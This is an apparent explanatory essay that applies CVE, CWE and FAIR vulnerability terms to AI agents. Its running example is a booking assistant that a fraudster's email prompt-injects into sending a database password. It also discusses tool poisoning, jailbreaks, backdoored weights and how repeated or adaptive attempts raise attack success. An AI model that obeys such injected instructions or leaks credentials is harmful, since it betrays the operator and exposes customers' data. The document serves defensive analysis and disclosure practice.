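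"Condition" is a better word for the missing boundary. It fits MITRE's current definition of a weakness and is compatible with David C's view that the missing boundary is simply part of how models work. It also resembles a predisposing condition, because it makes an attack more likely to succeed and the business using the model cannot remove it.

The clearer mistake is in the product built around the model. David C describes how developers put their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treat the response as if there were a robust boundary between the two. MITRE's glossary calls such an assumption "reliance" and gives the example of a program that decides whom to let in by looking up the name attached to an internet address. The program has a weakness because it depends on a lookup whose result attackers can fake. The booking assistant likewise has a weakness because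 its design depends on the model ignoring instructions in emails. Although the developer cannot give the model a boundary, they can change the design so that it does not depend on one.

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a guide to the relevant CWE entries, suggests that the distinction between "control" and "data" may not be as deep as many AI researchers think. CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but a developer deciding what to repair still needs to know where the behaviour comes from, because they can rewrite their own code but usually not the model.

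### What CWE-1427 leaves out, and the newer entries

CWE-1427 may not be the right entry for the booking assistant's main problem. MITRE cautions that the root cause might be a different weakness when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. It gives the same caution about jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. A jailbreak can succeed even if the product adds no outside data to the prompt, so the way the product builds the prompt is not necessarily at fault. MITRE does not name the entries analysts should use instead.

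The CWE-1427 label on a vulnerability record is only a rough guide to the cause. In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 vulnerability records that cite it. One describes a flaw in IBM's operating system IBM i, where an unqualified library call lets a user run code with administrator privileges. The description does not mention a language model, so someone probably chose the wrong CWE number.

The newer editions of CWE have not settled the matter. In April 2026 MITRE grouped 17 weaknesses that matter for AI products, of which 13 are ordinary software weaknesses and four are specific to AI. The four are CWE-1427 and weaknesses involving altered inputs that fool a recognition system, failure to check a model's output, and model settings that produce too many errors. The CWE Program (2025) announced the last of these, which is the most recent, in September 2025. MITRE acknowledged in April that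 it still had difficulty distinguishing common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses.

CWE 5.0, released in October 2026, has 16 new weaknesses, but MITRE's list of changes shows no additions to the AI-specific group. The examples in CWE-1427 changed, but its description did not. MITRE can now also record the stage of an AI system's development at which a weakness arises, so CWE-1427 has a new label for training.

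Some of the older entries may be more useful to the booking platform's developer. "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" applies when a product runs with more permissions than it needs, and MITRE now lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for it. The assistant can change the live customer database even while it answers a routine support email. The developer can fix this by restricting the assistant's permissions, whichever model it uses.

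## Vulnerability: a flaw that can be exploited in a particular system

A weakness becomes a vulnerability when somebody can exploit it in a particular system to do harm. With AI agents, analysts often agree that an attack would work but disagree about whether the vulnerability is in the model or in the application built around it. The answer affects who publishes a warning and who has to fix the vulnerability.

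### The conditions in the definition

MITRE defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that results from a weakness and can be exploited, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give a similar definition, then restate it as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The restatement is broader than the wording NVD quotes, because "conditions" can include a product's settings.

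Both definitions contain four conditions. The booking assistant's password leak meets three of them easily.

| Condition | The booking assistant | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is a flaw | The design relies on the model to ignore instructions in emails, and the assistant has more permissions than it needs | Yes |
| The flaw is in a particular component | It could be in the model, in OpenClaw or in the developer's own installation | Disputed |
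| Someone can exploit it | Anyone can write to the support address, and the assistant can send text back | Yes |
| Exploiting it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability | A fraudster obtains the database password | Yes, confidentiality |

The harm condition excludes some bad behaviour. If a stranger's email makes the assistant answer in rhyme, the business may look foolish, but the stranger gains no access or information. Under the CVE rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The rules also exclude brute-force flooding. A thousand emails an hour might stop the assistant from answering customers, but any vulnerability would be the lack of a common defence, such as a limit on how many emails the assistant processes.

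It can be hard to identify the flaw when every part works as its programmer intended. In *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory*, a draft written to support MITRE's CWE list, Christey and Harris (2009) distinguish the policy a developer intends from the policy the product implements. They say that a vulnerability may exist where the two differ. The booking platform's developer intends customers to be able to ask about their own bookings, but in practice anyone whose text can steer the model can use any of the assistant's tools. The developer never wrote down the intended policy, but the CVE definition allows for an implicit one.

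Deciding which component has the flaw is more difficult, partly because of default settings. Under the CVE rules, a default should count as a vulnerability in the product if it enables direct exploitation or causes surprising security behaviour. But it may be exempt if it is consistently well documented and widely known. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and the documentation describes this, so an analyst could argue for or against calling the default a vulnerability. If the sandbox were on by default and the developer had knowingly switched it off, the change would not normally count as a vulnerability in OpenClaw under the rules.

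The developer's own installation should not get a CVE record in any case, because the rules advise against assigning numbers to products that were never publicly available. It would still be vulnerable. CVE records are for telling other people about vulnerabilities, and some vulnerabilities concern only one business.

Under the same rules, conditions that depend on each other count as one vulnerability, so the three weaknesses behind the password leak would share one CVE number.

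### Four points in an SQL injection attack

Christey and Harris name four places in a system that matter when hostile input causes harm. Their draft is not MITRE's official position, but MITRE's current glossary still uses their terms for these places and illustrates them with SQL injection.

| Point | Definition | In the online shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction point | Where input enters the product from outside | The program reads the text from the search box |
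| Crossover point | The place after which the input no longer has a property the programmer expects | The program checks the text for dangerous characters, but does so incorrectly |
| Trigger point | The place after which the software can no longer stop itself from violating the policy | The program sends the finished SQL command to the database |
| Activation point | Where the violation happens and the payload takes effect | The database runs the command |

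The crossover point is the least obvious. Christey and Harris give the example of a program that should accept only digits in a telephone number, but the programmer checks only that the text contains at least one digit. The rest of the program then treats the text as a number, although it could also contain any other characters. Nothing harmful has happened yet, but the faulty check is the mistake that somebody has to correct.

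The four points can be far apart. For instance, a script that an attacker plants in a web page does nothing until a visitor's browser opens the page. Where the points fall can also depend on what the attacker wants. In one of Christey and Harris's examples, a program opens a file it should not have. If the attacker wants to read the file, the activation point comes later, when the program sends out the contents, but if the program opens the file for writing, the harm is immediate.

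(Christey and Harris call the four points together an "attack vector", whereas most analysts use that term only for the route by which an attack arrives.)

### The same points in an agent

Suppose the booking assistant's mail tool fetches the fraudster's email from the support inbox, which is the interaction point. The surrounding software adds the email to the model's context. The model then produces one tool call to open the workspace file and another to email the password to the fraudster, and the software carries out both.

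The trigger point is also fairly clear. It comes when the email tool passes the message to the mail server, because the assistant cannot recall it after that. The payload takes effect when the mail server sends the password on. If the instruction in the email had been to delete bookings, the trigger and activation points would be nearly the same as in SQL injection, with the assistant sending a command and the database running it. If the instruction had been to save a false note in long-term memory, activation might come weeks later.

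The mapping fails at the crossover point. The developer expects that a stranger's email will inform the assistant's answer without deciding what the assistant does. That expectation fails somewhere between the inbox and the mail server, but each step does its normal job:

- The software puts the email into the context, which it has to do if the assistant is to answer it.
- The model predicts the next token from everything in the context, using the same process that produces its useful replies.
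- The email tool sends a message to the address in the tool call.

In the shop, a programmer can find the faulty line of code and repair it, but the booking assistant has no such line. The closest thing to a mistake is in the model's calculation, which uses a huge number of weights (numbers the model learns in training) that no programmer wrote.

Christey and Harris noticed a milder version of this problem. They write that when a program lacks a check, there may be no code that an analyst can unambiguously "blame". They provisionally put the crossover point at the last place where the program could have made an explicit check.

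For the assistant, that place is just before the email tool sends the message, where ordinary code can check that the recipient is a known customer and that the message doesn't contain a password. But these checks don't test whether the incoming email has taken control of the model. A fraudster with a customer account could ask for another customer's address and pass both checks. So the convention identifies a good place for a safeguard but not the mistake itself. Christey and Harris caution that the four points suit weaknesses in handling input and may not be enough for weaknesses in behaviour, such as doing things in the wrong order. An agent that opens a password file to answer a support email seems to have both kinds.

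### NVIDIA's case against CVE records for models

If nobody can identify the faulty line of code, people can reasonably disagree about which product a vulnerability record should name. NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that it should almost never be the model. It says most proposed CVE records for models really describe flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical properties of models, such as their tendency to memorise training data.

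The argument has three main premises:

- **The model works as designed.** It performs inference, which means producing outputs from inputs with the weights it has learned. A hostile input gets a harmful output through the same process that gives everyone else a useful one.
- **The property is common to all models.** A CVE record for one model would only repeat that models are susceptible to a known family of attacks.
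- **CVE records exist for separate weaknesses that somebody can fix.** The repairs belong in the application, which can control access, monitor queries and filter outputs.

NVIDIA compares a model to a database under blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts private data one bit at a time through a long series of queries. The database returns the correct result for each query, and the vulnerability is in the application that let the attacker query it.

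NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to several types of attack. If someone copies a model by querying it many times, the service should have limited the queries or returned less detail. If a model reveals whether a person's record was in its training data, the system around it should have monitored or limited what it disclosed. If a jailbreak produces forbidden content, the application failed to detect or contain the hostile prompt. If code hidden in a model file runs when a program loads the file, NVIDIA blames the file format or the loading software, since converting the model to a safe format removes the danger.

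An attacker who tampers with training data can give a model a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. NVIDIA accepts that a CVE record may be appropriate in this one exception, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can identify and stop using. It adds that checking where data and models come from is often a better response.

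### Objections to the premises

"Works as designed" can mean that a model applies its weights correctly or that it behaves as its developers intended. A model that obeys a fraudster's email meets the first standard but fails the second, because developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text in emails and web pages. NVIDIA asks whether a model has failed its "intended inference function" in a way that violates a security property, and the answer depends on which standard defines the intended function.

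The CVE definition doesn't exempt products that work as designed. An insecure default setting does what its programmer intended, but under the CVE rules it should usually count as a vulnerability. The definition refers to a policy, which can be implicit, while NVIDIA describes it as requiring the violation of a confidentiality, integrity or availability "guarantee". A product can therefore have a vulnerability even if its supplier guarantees nothing.

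All models are susceptible, but to different degrees. The Kiro Web record, for example, names specific models, which could help a user choose another. The CVE list also includes flaws that many products share. Its rules cite records for cryptographic algorithms that became insecure as computers got faster, which affected everyone who used them.

NVIDIA's premise about fixes conflicts with the CVE rules, under which organisations should assign CVE numbers "whether or not a Fix is available". Its claim that a record should help someone act is stronger, but "the application should have detected the attack" is not always useful advice. Under these rules, getting past an inherently imperfect detection method should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw of its own. An application whose only failing is that its filter missed a cleverly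 worded email might therefore have no vulnerability under the rules. NVIDIA's argument would then attribute the problem to the application, where it would go unrecorded.

The database comparison has a different problem, which is that databases offer parameterised queries and language models have no equivalent. The developer of an email assistant therefore hasn't ignored a safe alternative. The comparison works better for permissions. A shop can limit what its search page can read from the database, and the booking platform's developer can limit the assistant in much the same way.

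The exception for poisoned weights is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. A backdoored model performs inference with its learned weights, just like any other model. NVIDIA treats it differently because the problem is specific to one model and people can trace it. By that reasoning, an accidental flaw that made one model unusually easy to hijack should qualify for the exception too.

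### Whether a secure way of using the model exists

The CVE rules have a better test for choosing between the model and the application, although it was written for products in general. The test applies when one product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality of another.

| Can developers use the functionality securely? | CVE numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Yes | One for each vulnerable product that uses it |
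| No | A single number for the shared problem |
| Uncertain | One for each known vulnerable product |

A developer can use a language model securely for some tasks, even if it follows instructions from strangers. For example, an assistant that only drafts replies for a person to check can do limited damage. The flaw in the booking assistant is therefore mainly that its designer gave such a model access to passwords and customer records, so the vulnerability record would belong to the application. NVIDIA reaches the same conclusion, but the argument here does not depend on the claim that the model is working properly.

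In most real cases, the test places the vulnerability in the application, partly because an analyst who is unsure should assign each product its own number. A possible exception is a task that requires reading strangers' messages and acting freely on private data. Restricting the agent until it is safe could remove the reason for having it, so there may be no secure way to use any current model for such a task. That would be a reason for a single, shared record, although the developer still chose to give the model that task.

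The CVE Program's AI working group seems to agree. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which approves the rules, describe a draft guide on prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than models. The board also discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

### Which AI flaws get a CVE number

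Organisations called numbering authorities assign CVE numbers, and many are companies that do so for their own products. Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, an authority must not assign or refuse a number solely because of the type of technology involved, and the rules name artificial intelligence as an example. An authority that can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign a number, so that people have a way to discuss the issue.

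Companies have a lot of discretion within these rules. In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) covers technical flaws in its products that could reasonably compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, if they were found outside its standard internal security processes. It excludes or generally excludes:

- jailbreaks, hallucinations, policy bypasses and other matters of model behaviour, which have separate reporting channels
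- problems on OpenAI's own servers
- flaws that are not exploitable or not important
- misconfigurations, informational findings and "defense-in-depth" fixes, which add a further layer of protection.

The policy does not mention prompt injection. Suppose OpenAI ran the booking assistant as an online service and a fraudster's email made the assistant send out a password. The loss of confidentiality would put the flaw within the policy's scope, but OpenAI would fix the flaw on its own servers, so it generally would not assign a number. If the fix was a new confirmation step, OpenAI might also regard it as defence in depth.

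This makes some sense, because users of an online service have no update to install. But they may still need to know about the vulnerability. The booking business, for example, would want to change its database password and check whether anyone had used it. Under the CVE rules, numbering authorities should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a number when other parties need to act or assess their risk. The rules also provide a label for records that cover only hosted services. Amazon published a record for Kiro Web, a hosted product.

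A company's refusal to assign a CVE number isn't final either. If an alleged vulnerability is already public and the company's policy rules out assigning a number, an organisation higher up in the CVE Program must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, that organisation must have another authority assign the number.

Many AI companies do not say clearly which reports they accept as vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Companies that provide models were the most likely to recognise them, while many companies that build applications on those models had generic policies that did not address AI security. If vulnerabilities mostly belong to applications, as NVIDIA argues, application companies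 are responsible for most of them.

### Reachability in the 2026 pilot

AI has also changed how people find vulnerabilities. By early August 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers that year, probably a record for a single numbering authority, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The CVE Program had recently given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign numbers to flaws that their models find in certain software.

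The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which sets the rules for this six-month trial, adds a condition about whether untrusted input can reach the flaw. The companies must not assign a number if untrusted input can reach the flaw only when the software is set up in a way that is unsupported or has no meaningful security relevance in the real world.

Suppose a model finds careless code in a program for designing kitchen cabinets. The program crashes on a malformed file, but its users only open files they made themselves. It is technically possible to connect the program to a public website and let strangers upload files, but if the manufacturer doesn't support that use and hardly anyone would try it, the flaw would not get a number under the pilot.

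This makes "can be exploited" narrower than "could be exploited in some imaginable system". The pilot does not set a general rule for flaws in AI models, but the booking assistant's flaw clearly counts as a vulnerability under the same test. Strangers' emails reach the model because answering them is part of its job, so the assistant is exposed without the unusual set-up that the cabinet program needs.

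### How many CVE records concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec security workshop, analysed about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Reading that many by hand would be impractical, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort them. It used an actor-critic pattern, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system then matched the records on attacks against AI to categories in a NIST taxonomy.

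| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as the software used to build or run models | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI, where the attack is on the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore describe ordinary software flaws. This is weak evidence for NVIDIA's view that vulnerabilities lie mainly in the surrounding software. If companies exclude jailbreaks and other model behaviour from their CVE policies, few records of them will exist, however common they are. Maugeri also found that some categories in NIST's taxonomy were underrepresented and concluded that current disclosure practices capture attacks on AI poorly.

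The small percentages are sensitive to sorting errors. If the system had wrongly placed one in 200 of the unrelated records in the adversarial group, those errors would account for about 630 records, nearly the whole group. The counts also depend on how "AI-related" is defined. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from a security vendor, counts more than 6,000 AI-related vulnerabilities since 2018, three times Maugeri's figure. The longer period probably explains only part of the difference.

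Maugeri's data also ends before the surge of AI-discovered flaws in 2026. The ratio between the groups may have changed since then, because models that search source code would tend to find ordinary software flaws.

### What "fixed" means when the flaw remains

A flaw that nobody can remove completely is still a vulnerability. The CVE rules call for assigning it a number even when no fix exists. It is harder to say when a developer has reduced a flaw enough that it should no longer count as a vulnerability.

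Security does not normally require a zero chance of success. An attacker might guess a long cryptographic key on the first try, but nobody calls that a vulnerability, because the odds are negligible. Resistance to prompt injection is different in practice. The odds are much less certain, attackers can adapt their wording, and the fraudster can send the booking business as many emails as they like. Whether the remaining chance is acceptable depends partly on what the assistant can do when an attack succeeds. (Some researchers go further and define vulnerability itself as a probability, an idea that the next section takes up.)

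Published records describe a more specific problem, which avoids this difficulty. One record under MITRE's prompt injection entry concerns GitLab, a service for managing software projects. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task list that outsiders can't normally see. The record lists three releases that no longer have the flaw.

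GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* gives another example, from a set of Amazon tools for AI agents. One tool runs Python code and is supposed to ask a person for consent. An attacker's prompt could bypass that request and run code on the machine. Amazon recommends upgrading to version 0.8.5.

"Fixed" in these records means that a particular harm should no longer occur in a particular version, not that the model can recognise every hostile instruction. The consent request is ordinary software, so Amazon can repair it even if attackers can still influence the actions the model proposes.

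The same approach works for the booking assistant, as long as the developer is specific about what each change achieves.

| Change | What it fixes | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the database password out of the assistant's reach | Theft of that password through the assistant | Theft of customer records, if the assistant can still read them |
| Require the developer to approve every outgoing email | Leaks by email, if the developer checks each message carefully | Leaks through web browsing or commands |
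| Switch to a model that resists injection better | Nothing completely, though attacks may succeed less often | All the same harms |

The developer could write "fixed" beside the first change and "reduced" beside the last. If a new attack later worked against the more resistant model, the attack would not necessarily reveal a new vulnerability. The CVE rules let a numbering authority treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix either as a new vulnerability or as part of the old one. For language models, keeping the old CVE number usually seems better, since a separate record for each rewording of an attack would not be useful.

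An incomplete fix also makes it hard to decide when to publish a vulnerability. Companies usually ask researchers to keep a vulnerability secret until a repair is ready, and participants at a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) discussed whether this can work when AI vulnerabilities are "unpatchable". OpenAI's policy allows disclosure once there is a solution or a "sufficient mitigation", but the company decides what is sufficient. Researchers who wait for a complete repair to the model could wait indefinitely. The booking platform's developer would be better off with an early warning, because they can move the password the same day.

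## Exploit: the input that makes an attack work, and how often it works

A vulnerability does no damage until somebody finds an exploit, an input that takes advantage of it. An exploit for ordinary software usually keeps working until someone changes the software, but an exploit for an AI agent may work on one run and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report how often attacks on agents succeed, but these figures are easy to misread.

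### Exploit, payload, proof of concept and attack

For the booking assistant, an exploit could be a specific email worded so that the assistant sends the database password to a stranger.

| Term | Meaning | In the booking assistant's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack technique | A general way of attacking | Putting instructions for the model in a customer's email |
| Exploit | A concrete input or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability | One email with one particular wording |
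| Payload | The part of an exploit that carries the attacker's intended effect | The request for the password, and the address to send it to |
| Proof of concept | A demonstration that someone can exploit the vulnerability | An email that makes the assistant add an agreed word to its reply |
| Attack | A deliberate attempt to violate the system's security | The fraudster sending the email, whether or not it works |

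An attack happens at a particular time, whereas people can save, copy and reuse an exploit. An attack can also succeed without an exploit. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, notes that a security incident may involve no exploit or vulnerability. For example, a thief with a stolen password can log in even if the login software has no flaw. Shirey uses "attack" for both the attempt and the method behind it, so "technique" is a clearer word for the method.

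Official definitions of "exploit" fit agents badly. CERT/CC defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which excludes an email in plain English. The definition in *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is too broad: "a technique to breach the security of a network or information system". If researchers announce an exploit in this sense, a developer can't tell whether they have one working email or a general approach that thousands of emails could follow.

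Researchers often write a proof of concept to show a software company that a vulnerability is real, and they can give it a harmless payload. In SQL injection, the payload often makes little difference to whether the exploit works, because a string that changes one database command can usually be adapted to change another. With a language model, whether the exploit works can depend on the payload. A model might add a harmless word to its reply but refuse to send out a password, so a proof of concept can overstate the danger. The company might also dismiss the harmless version as trivial, even though a better-worded request for the password would have succeeded.

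A vulnerability can exist before anyone has an exploit for it. A developer might notice that strangers' emails reach a model that can read the password file, and conclude from attacks on similar agents that somebody could write an email that exploits this. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Exploitation* sorts vulnerabilities by the evidence of exploitation so far. "Active" means there is reliable evidence of real attackers using an exploit. "Public PoC" means a proof of concept is public or the vulnerability has a well-known method of exploitation. "None" means a reasonable search found neither.

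CERT/CC's examples of flaws with well-known methods include SQL injection and command injection. They don't include MITRE's entry for prompt injection, but the list is only illustrative, and the method for prompt injection is surely well known by now. An analyst should therefore rarely choose "none" for an agent that might follow instructions in strangers' emails.

### When the exploit is ordinary language

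The fraudster's email could be identical to one from a customer who has changed jobs and wants a booking confirmation sent to a new address. Unlike an SQL injection string, it needs no special characters or malformed data that a program could look for.

Defenders often search for an attack signature, a pattern that identifies a known attack. Blocking one email stops that exploit, but attackers can reword or translate the message and use the same technique again.

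Attackers also need less technical skill. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) collected attacks through an online game in which 947 people tried to manipulate ten simulated agents. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (about 6%) worked at least once.

Language exploits often depend on their setting. Bazinska and colleagues found that attacks became much less effective when moved to new settings. *MCPTox* (2025) reports a similar result for tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool description that the agent reads before deciding which tools to use. Payloads from other indirect prompt injection tests succeeded much less often when the researchers put them into tool descriptions. An agent that resists a list of old attacks may therefore still be easy to exploit with attacks written for it.

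The same email can also succeed once and fail the next time. The software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so two runs with an identical context can lead to different tool calls. In practice the context also varies, because the assistant's stored notes and recent conversations change from day to day.

### Whether a 2% success rate is enough

If the fraudster's email obtained the password in only 2% of runs, that low success rate alone would be a poor reason to say that the email is not an exploit. None of the definitions sets a minimum success rate, and conventional exploits can be unreliable too. The attack on symbolic links, for example, requires the attacker to act between two steps of a program, and an attacker who misses the moment can try again.

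A better test is whether the email makes the leak more likely. If the assistant also sent the password in 2% of its replies to genuine customers, the fraudster's wording would have no effect, and the developer would have a worse problem, because the assistant would leak the password without an attack. A tester therefore needs to run some ordinary emails for comparison.

The tester also needs enough runs to estimate the success rate. One success in 50 runs is an observed rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 11%. If the true rate is 2%, a tester who tries the email only ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes and may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The tester would need 149 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

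The danger of an exploit that works 2% of the time depends largely on how easily and safely the attacker can try again. A burglar who fails 49 times out of 50 will probably be caught, but a fraudster can send 50 emails in an afternoon.

### Repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

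1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.02, the fraudster has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about an 87% chance in 100.

If attempts aren't independent, the real chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. It is lower when an attack that fails once tends to fail again. If the software always picks the most likely token, sending the same email in the same context will usually produce the same result. The 2% could also be an average over different installations. Suppose 2% of installations always leak the password and the rest never do. A fraudster who sends 100 emails to one installation then has a 2% chance of success, not 87%. The developer might also notice the first few strange emails and block the sender.

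The formula underestimates the chance of success when the fraudster learns from failure. Suppose each reply from the assistant helps the fraudster improve the next email, so that the chance of success rises by two percentage points per attempt, from 2% on the first to 20% on the tenth. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then about 69%, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 2% for every attempt.

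It is better to measure repeated attempts directly. A tester can give an attacker a fixed number of attempts, let them adapt to the agent's replies, and report how often at least one attempt succeeds.

### Vulnerability as a probability

Some risk analysts use "vulnerability" to mean the success rate of an attack. The word has this meaning in Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that the industry consortium The Open Group publishes as a standard. The consortium's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines vulnerability as the probability that a threat event will become a loss event. A threat event occurs when someone or something acts against an asset, and it becomes a loss event if it breaches or impairs the asset. If 100 fraudulent emails lead to two leaks, the vulnerability is 2%.

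| | CVE Program | FAIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a vulnerability is | A flaw that someone can exploit | A probability |
| Form of the answer | Yes or no | From 0% to 100% |
| What it depends on | The product and its security policy | Also the attackers, the route they use and the safeguards in place |
| Main use | Identifying flaws so that people can repair them | Estimating how often losses will occur |

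FAIR's definition of vulnerability as a probability suits measured attack success rates better than the yes-or-no definition. Under the yes-or-no definition, an agent that obeys 60% of injected instructions and one that obeys 0.5% may both be vulnerable, although the difference would matter a great deal to a developer choosing between them. The yes-or-no definition works better for deciding whether to publish a CVE record, because FAIR's probability can vary with where a product is used. The same version of an assistant could have a higher probability at a bank that attracts skilled criminals than at a small booking business.

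According to the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology*, The Open Group now accepts "susceptibility" as a synonym for vulnerability in this sense. It is the clearer word when analyzing agents, because an analyst can call a flaw a vulnerability and say that the assistant's susceptibility to it is 2%.

The institute's *What Is Vulnerability?* criticizes the usual definitions for relying on other vague terms, such as "weakness" and "exploit". The criticism is fair, but FAIR's definition also relies on an analyst's judgement about what counts as a threat event. If the analyst counts every clumsy spam message as an attempt to steal the password, the estimated susceptibility falls even though the assistant is no safer.

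An attack success rate from a test also can't automatically be used as a FAIR probability, because the model can obey an attacker without causing a loss. Suppose the model follows the fraudster's instructions in 20% of attempts, and a check on outgoing email stops nine out of ten of the resulting messages. A test of the model alone would give a success rate of 20%, but the susceptibility of the whole assistant would be 2%.

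According to the Open Group, vulnerability depends on the kind of force and the route it takes. Its example is a rope, whose tensile strength matters if someone hangs a weight on it but not if someone sets fire to it. The success rate of attacks through malicious emails therefore can't be used as the rate for malicious web pages.

The standard also lets analysts estimate the probability by comparing attackers' capability with the strength of the safeguards. For example, an analyst might estimate that a password resists 80% of attackers. This comparison is harder to make for AI agents, because an unskilled attacker can paste in an email that a skilled one wrote.

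The Open Group also assumes that the factors in its risk model are independent. A persistent fraudster can undermine that assumption, because their attempts may improve as they make more of them. The number of threat events and the chance that each one succeeds would then rise together.

### What two tests measured

Bazinska and colleagues used the attacks from their game to compare 34 language models. They reconstructed the moment in each agent's work when the attacker's text reaches the model, and scored what the model did next, without running the complete agent. This kept differences in the surrounding software, such as the email tool, from affecting the comparison.

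Each of the ten simulated agents had three levels of defence:

- The lowest level had only minimal security instructions.
- The next had more detailed instructions and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack.
- The third added a check to the lowest level, in which the same model judged whether something was wrong.

The researchers selected the 210 strongest attacks, seven for each agent at each level. They then ran each agent's 21 attacks five times at each of its three levels, for a total of 3,150 runs per model.

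They scored each result from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the attacker's goal, then averaged the scores. The average is not strictly an attack success rate, because a model with a score of 0.3 might give the attacker everything in 30% of runs or something partly useful in every run. The difference matters for a password, since half a password may be of little use.

The scores depended heavily on the choice of attacks. The 210 selected attacks averaged 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the attacks the researchers released publicly. A company that tested its agent only with the public set could get a much more reassuring result without making the agent any safer.

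Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most secure models in the test. Reasoning before answering generally improved security, except in the smallest models, while model size made little difference. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only eighth and fourteenth. One of these, Kimi K2 Thinking, had the best score of any open-weight model, 0.34. Newer models have been released since 2025, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but the finding that capability does not guarantee security is more likely to remain useful.

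*MCPXKIT* (2025) examined attacks through tool descriptions in agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In one type of attack, a malicious description changed how the agent used other, harmless tools. In another, the description called the malicious tool the "best" option so that the agent would choose it. The researchers ran each attack ten times in each case and counted a run as a success if the agent used the malicious tool or produced the result the attacker intended. Both types succeeded more than 70% of the time.

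This is good evidence that the agents relied heavily on tool descriptions, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of the rate. Eight successes out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%. The result can't be compared with the 0.56 from the other test because the two tests used different attacks and success criteria.

### Adaptive attackers and consequences

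An attack success rate usually describes a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can adapt. The players in the game wrote their attacks against seven models, all older than the best performers in the final test. They could not adapt their attacks to the newer models, which may partly explain why those models did better. Bazinska and colleagues found that the ranking stayed fairly stable when they changed how they selected attacks, but this does not show how well the models would have resisted people attacking them directly.

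The game also made attacking easier in one respect, because players saw a numerical score after every attempt and knew when they were getting closer. Someone who writes to the booking business sees only the assistant's reply, if there is one. A real fraudster's success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the benchmark, depending on how much the fraudster can learn from the replies and how long they persist.

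A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm an attack does. The booking assistant could obey only 1% of injected instructions and still lose the whole customer database. In the comparison of 34 models, every simulated agent counted equally toward the total score, regardless of how much harm a successful attack on it would cause.

Bazinska and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure how likely a malicious document is to reach the model, or how an attack spreads through other software afterwards. Nor did they measure how useful the models were, so a model that refused every request would score as very secure on this test despite being useless for answering customers.

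### Exploitable and exploited

A high success rate shows that attackers could exploit a system, not that anyone has. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* uses "exploitable" to describe how easily an attacker can take advantage of a vulnerability, which depends on factors such as the skill required and whether a proof of concept is public. It uses "exploited" when there is reliable evidence that someone has tried to take advantage of the vulnerability in a real attack.

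CISA keeps a public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A failed attack can help get a vulnerability listed, even if the target was a honeypot, which is a decoy system that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count, so the 10,935 successful attacks in the game would not put anything in the catalogue.

The catalogue probably misses some exploited agents, so an agent's absence from it is weak evidence that nobody has attacked that agent. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number and a clear remedy, and many flaws in agents have neither. CISA also describes exploitation as the use of "malicious code", so it is unclear whether an email in ordinary English that makes an agent use its tools in the normal way would qualify.

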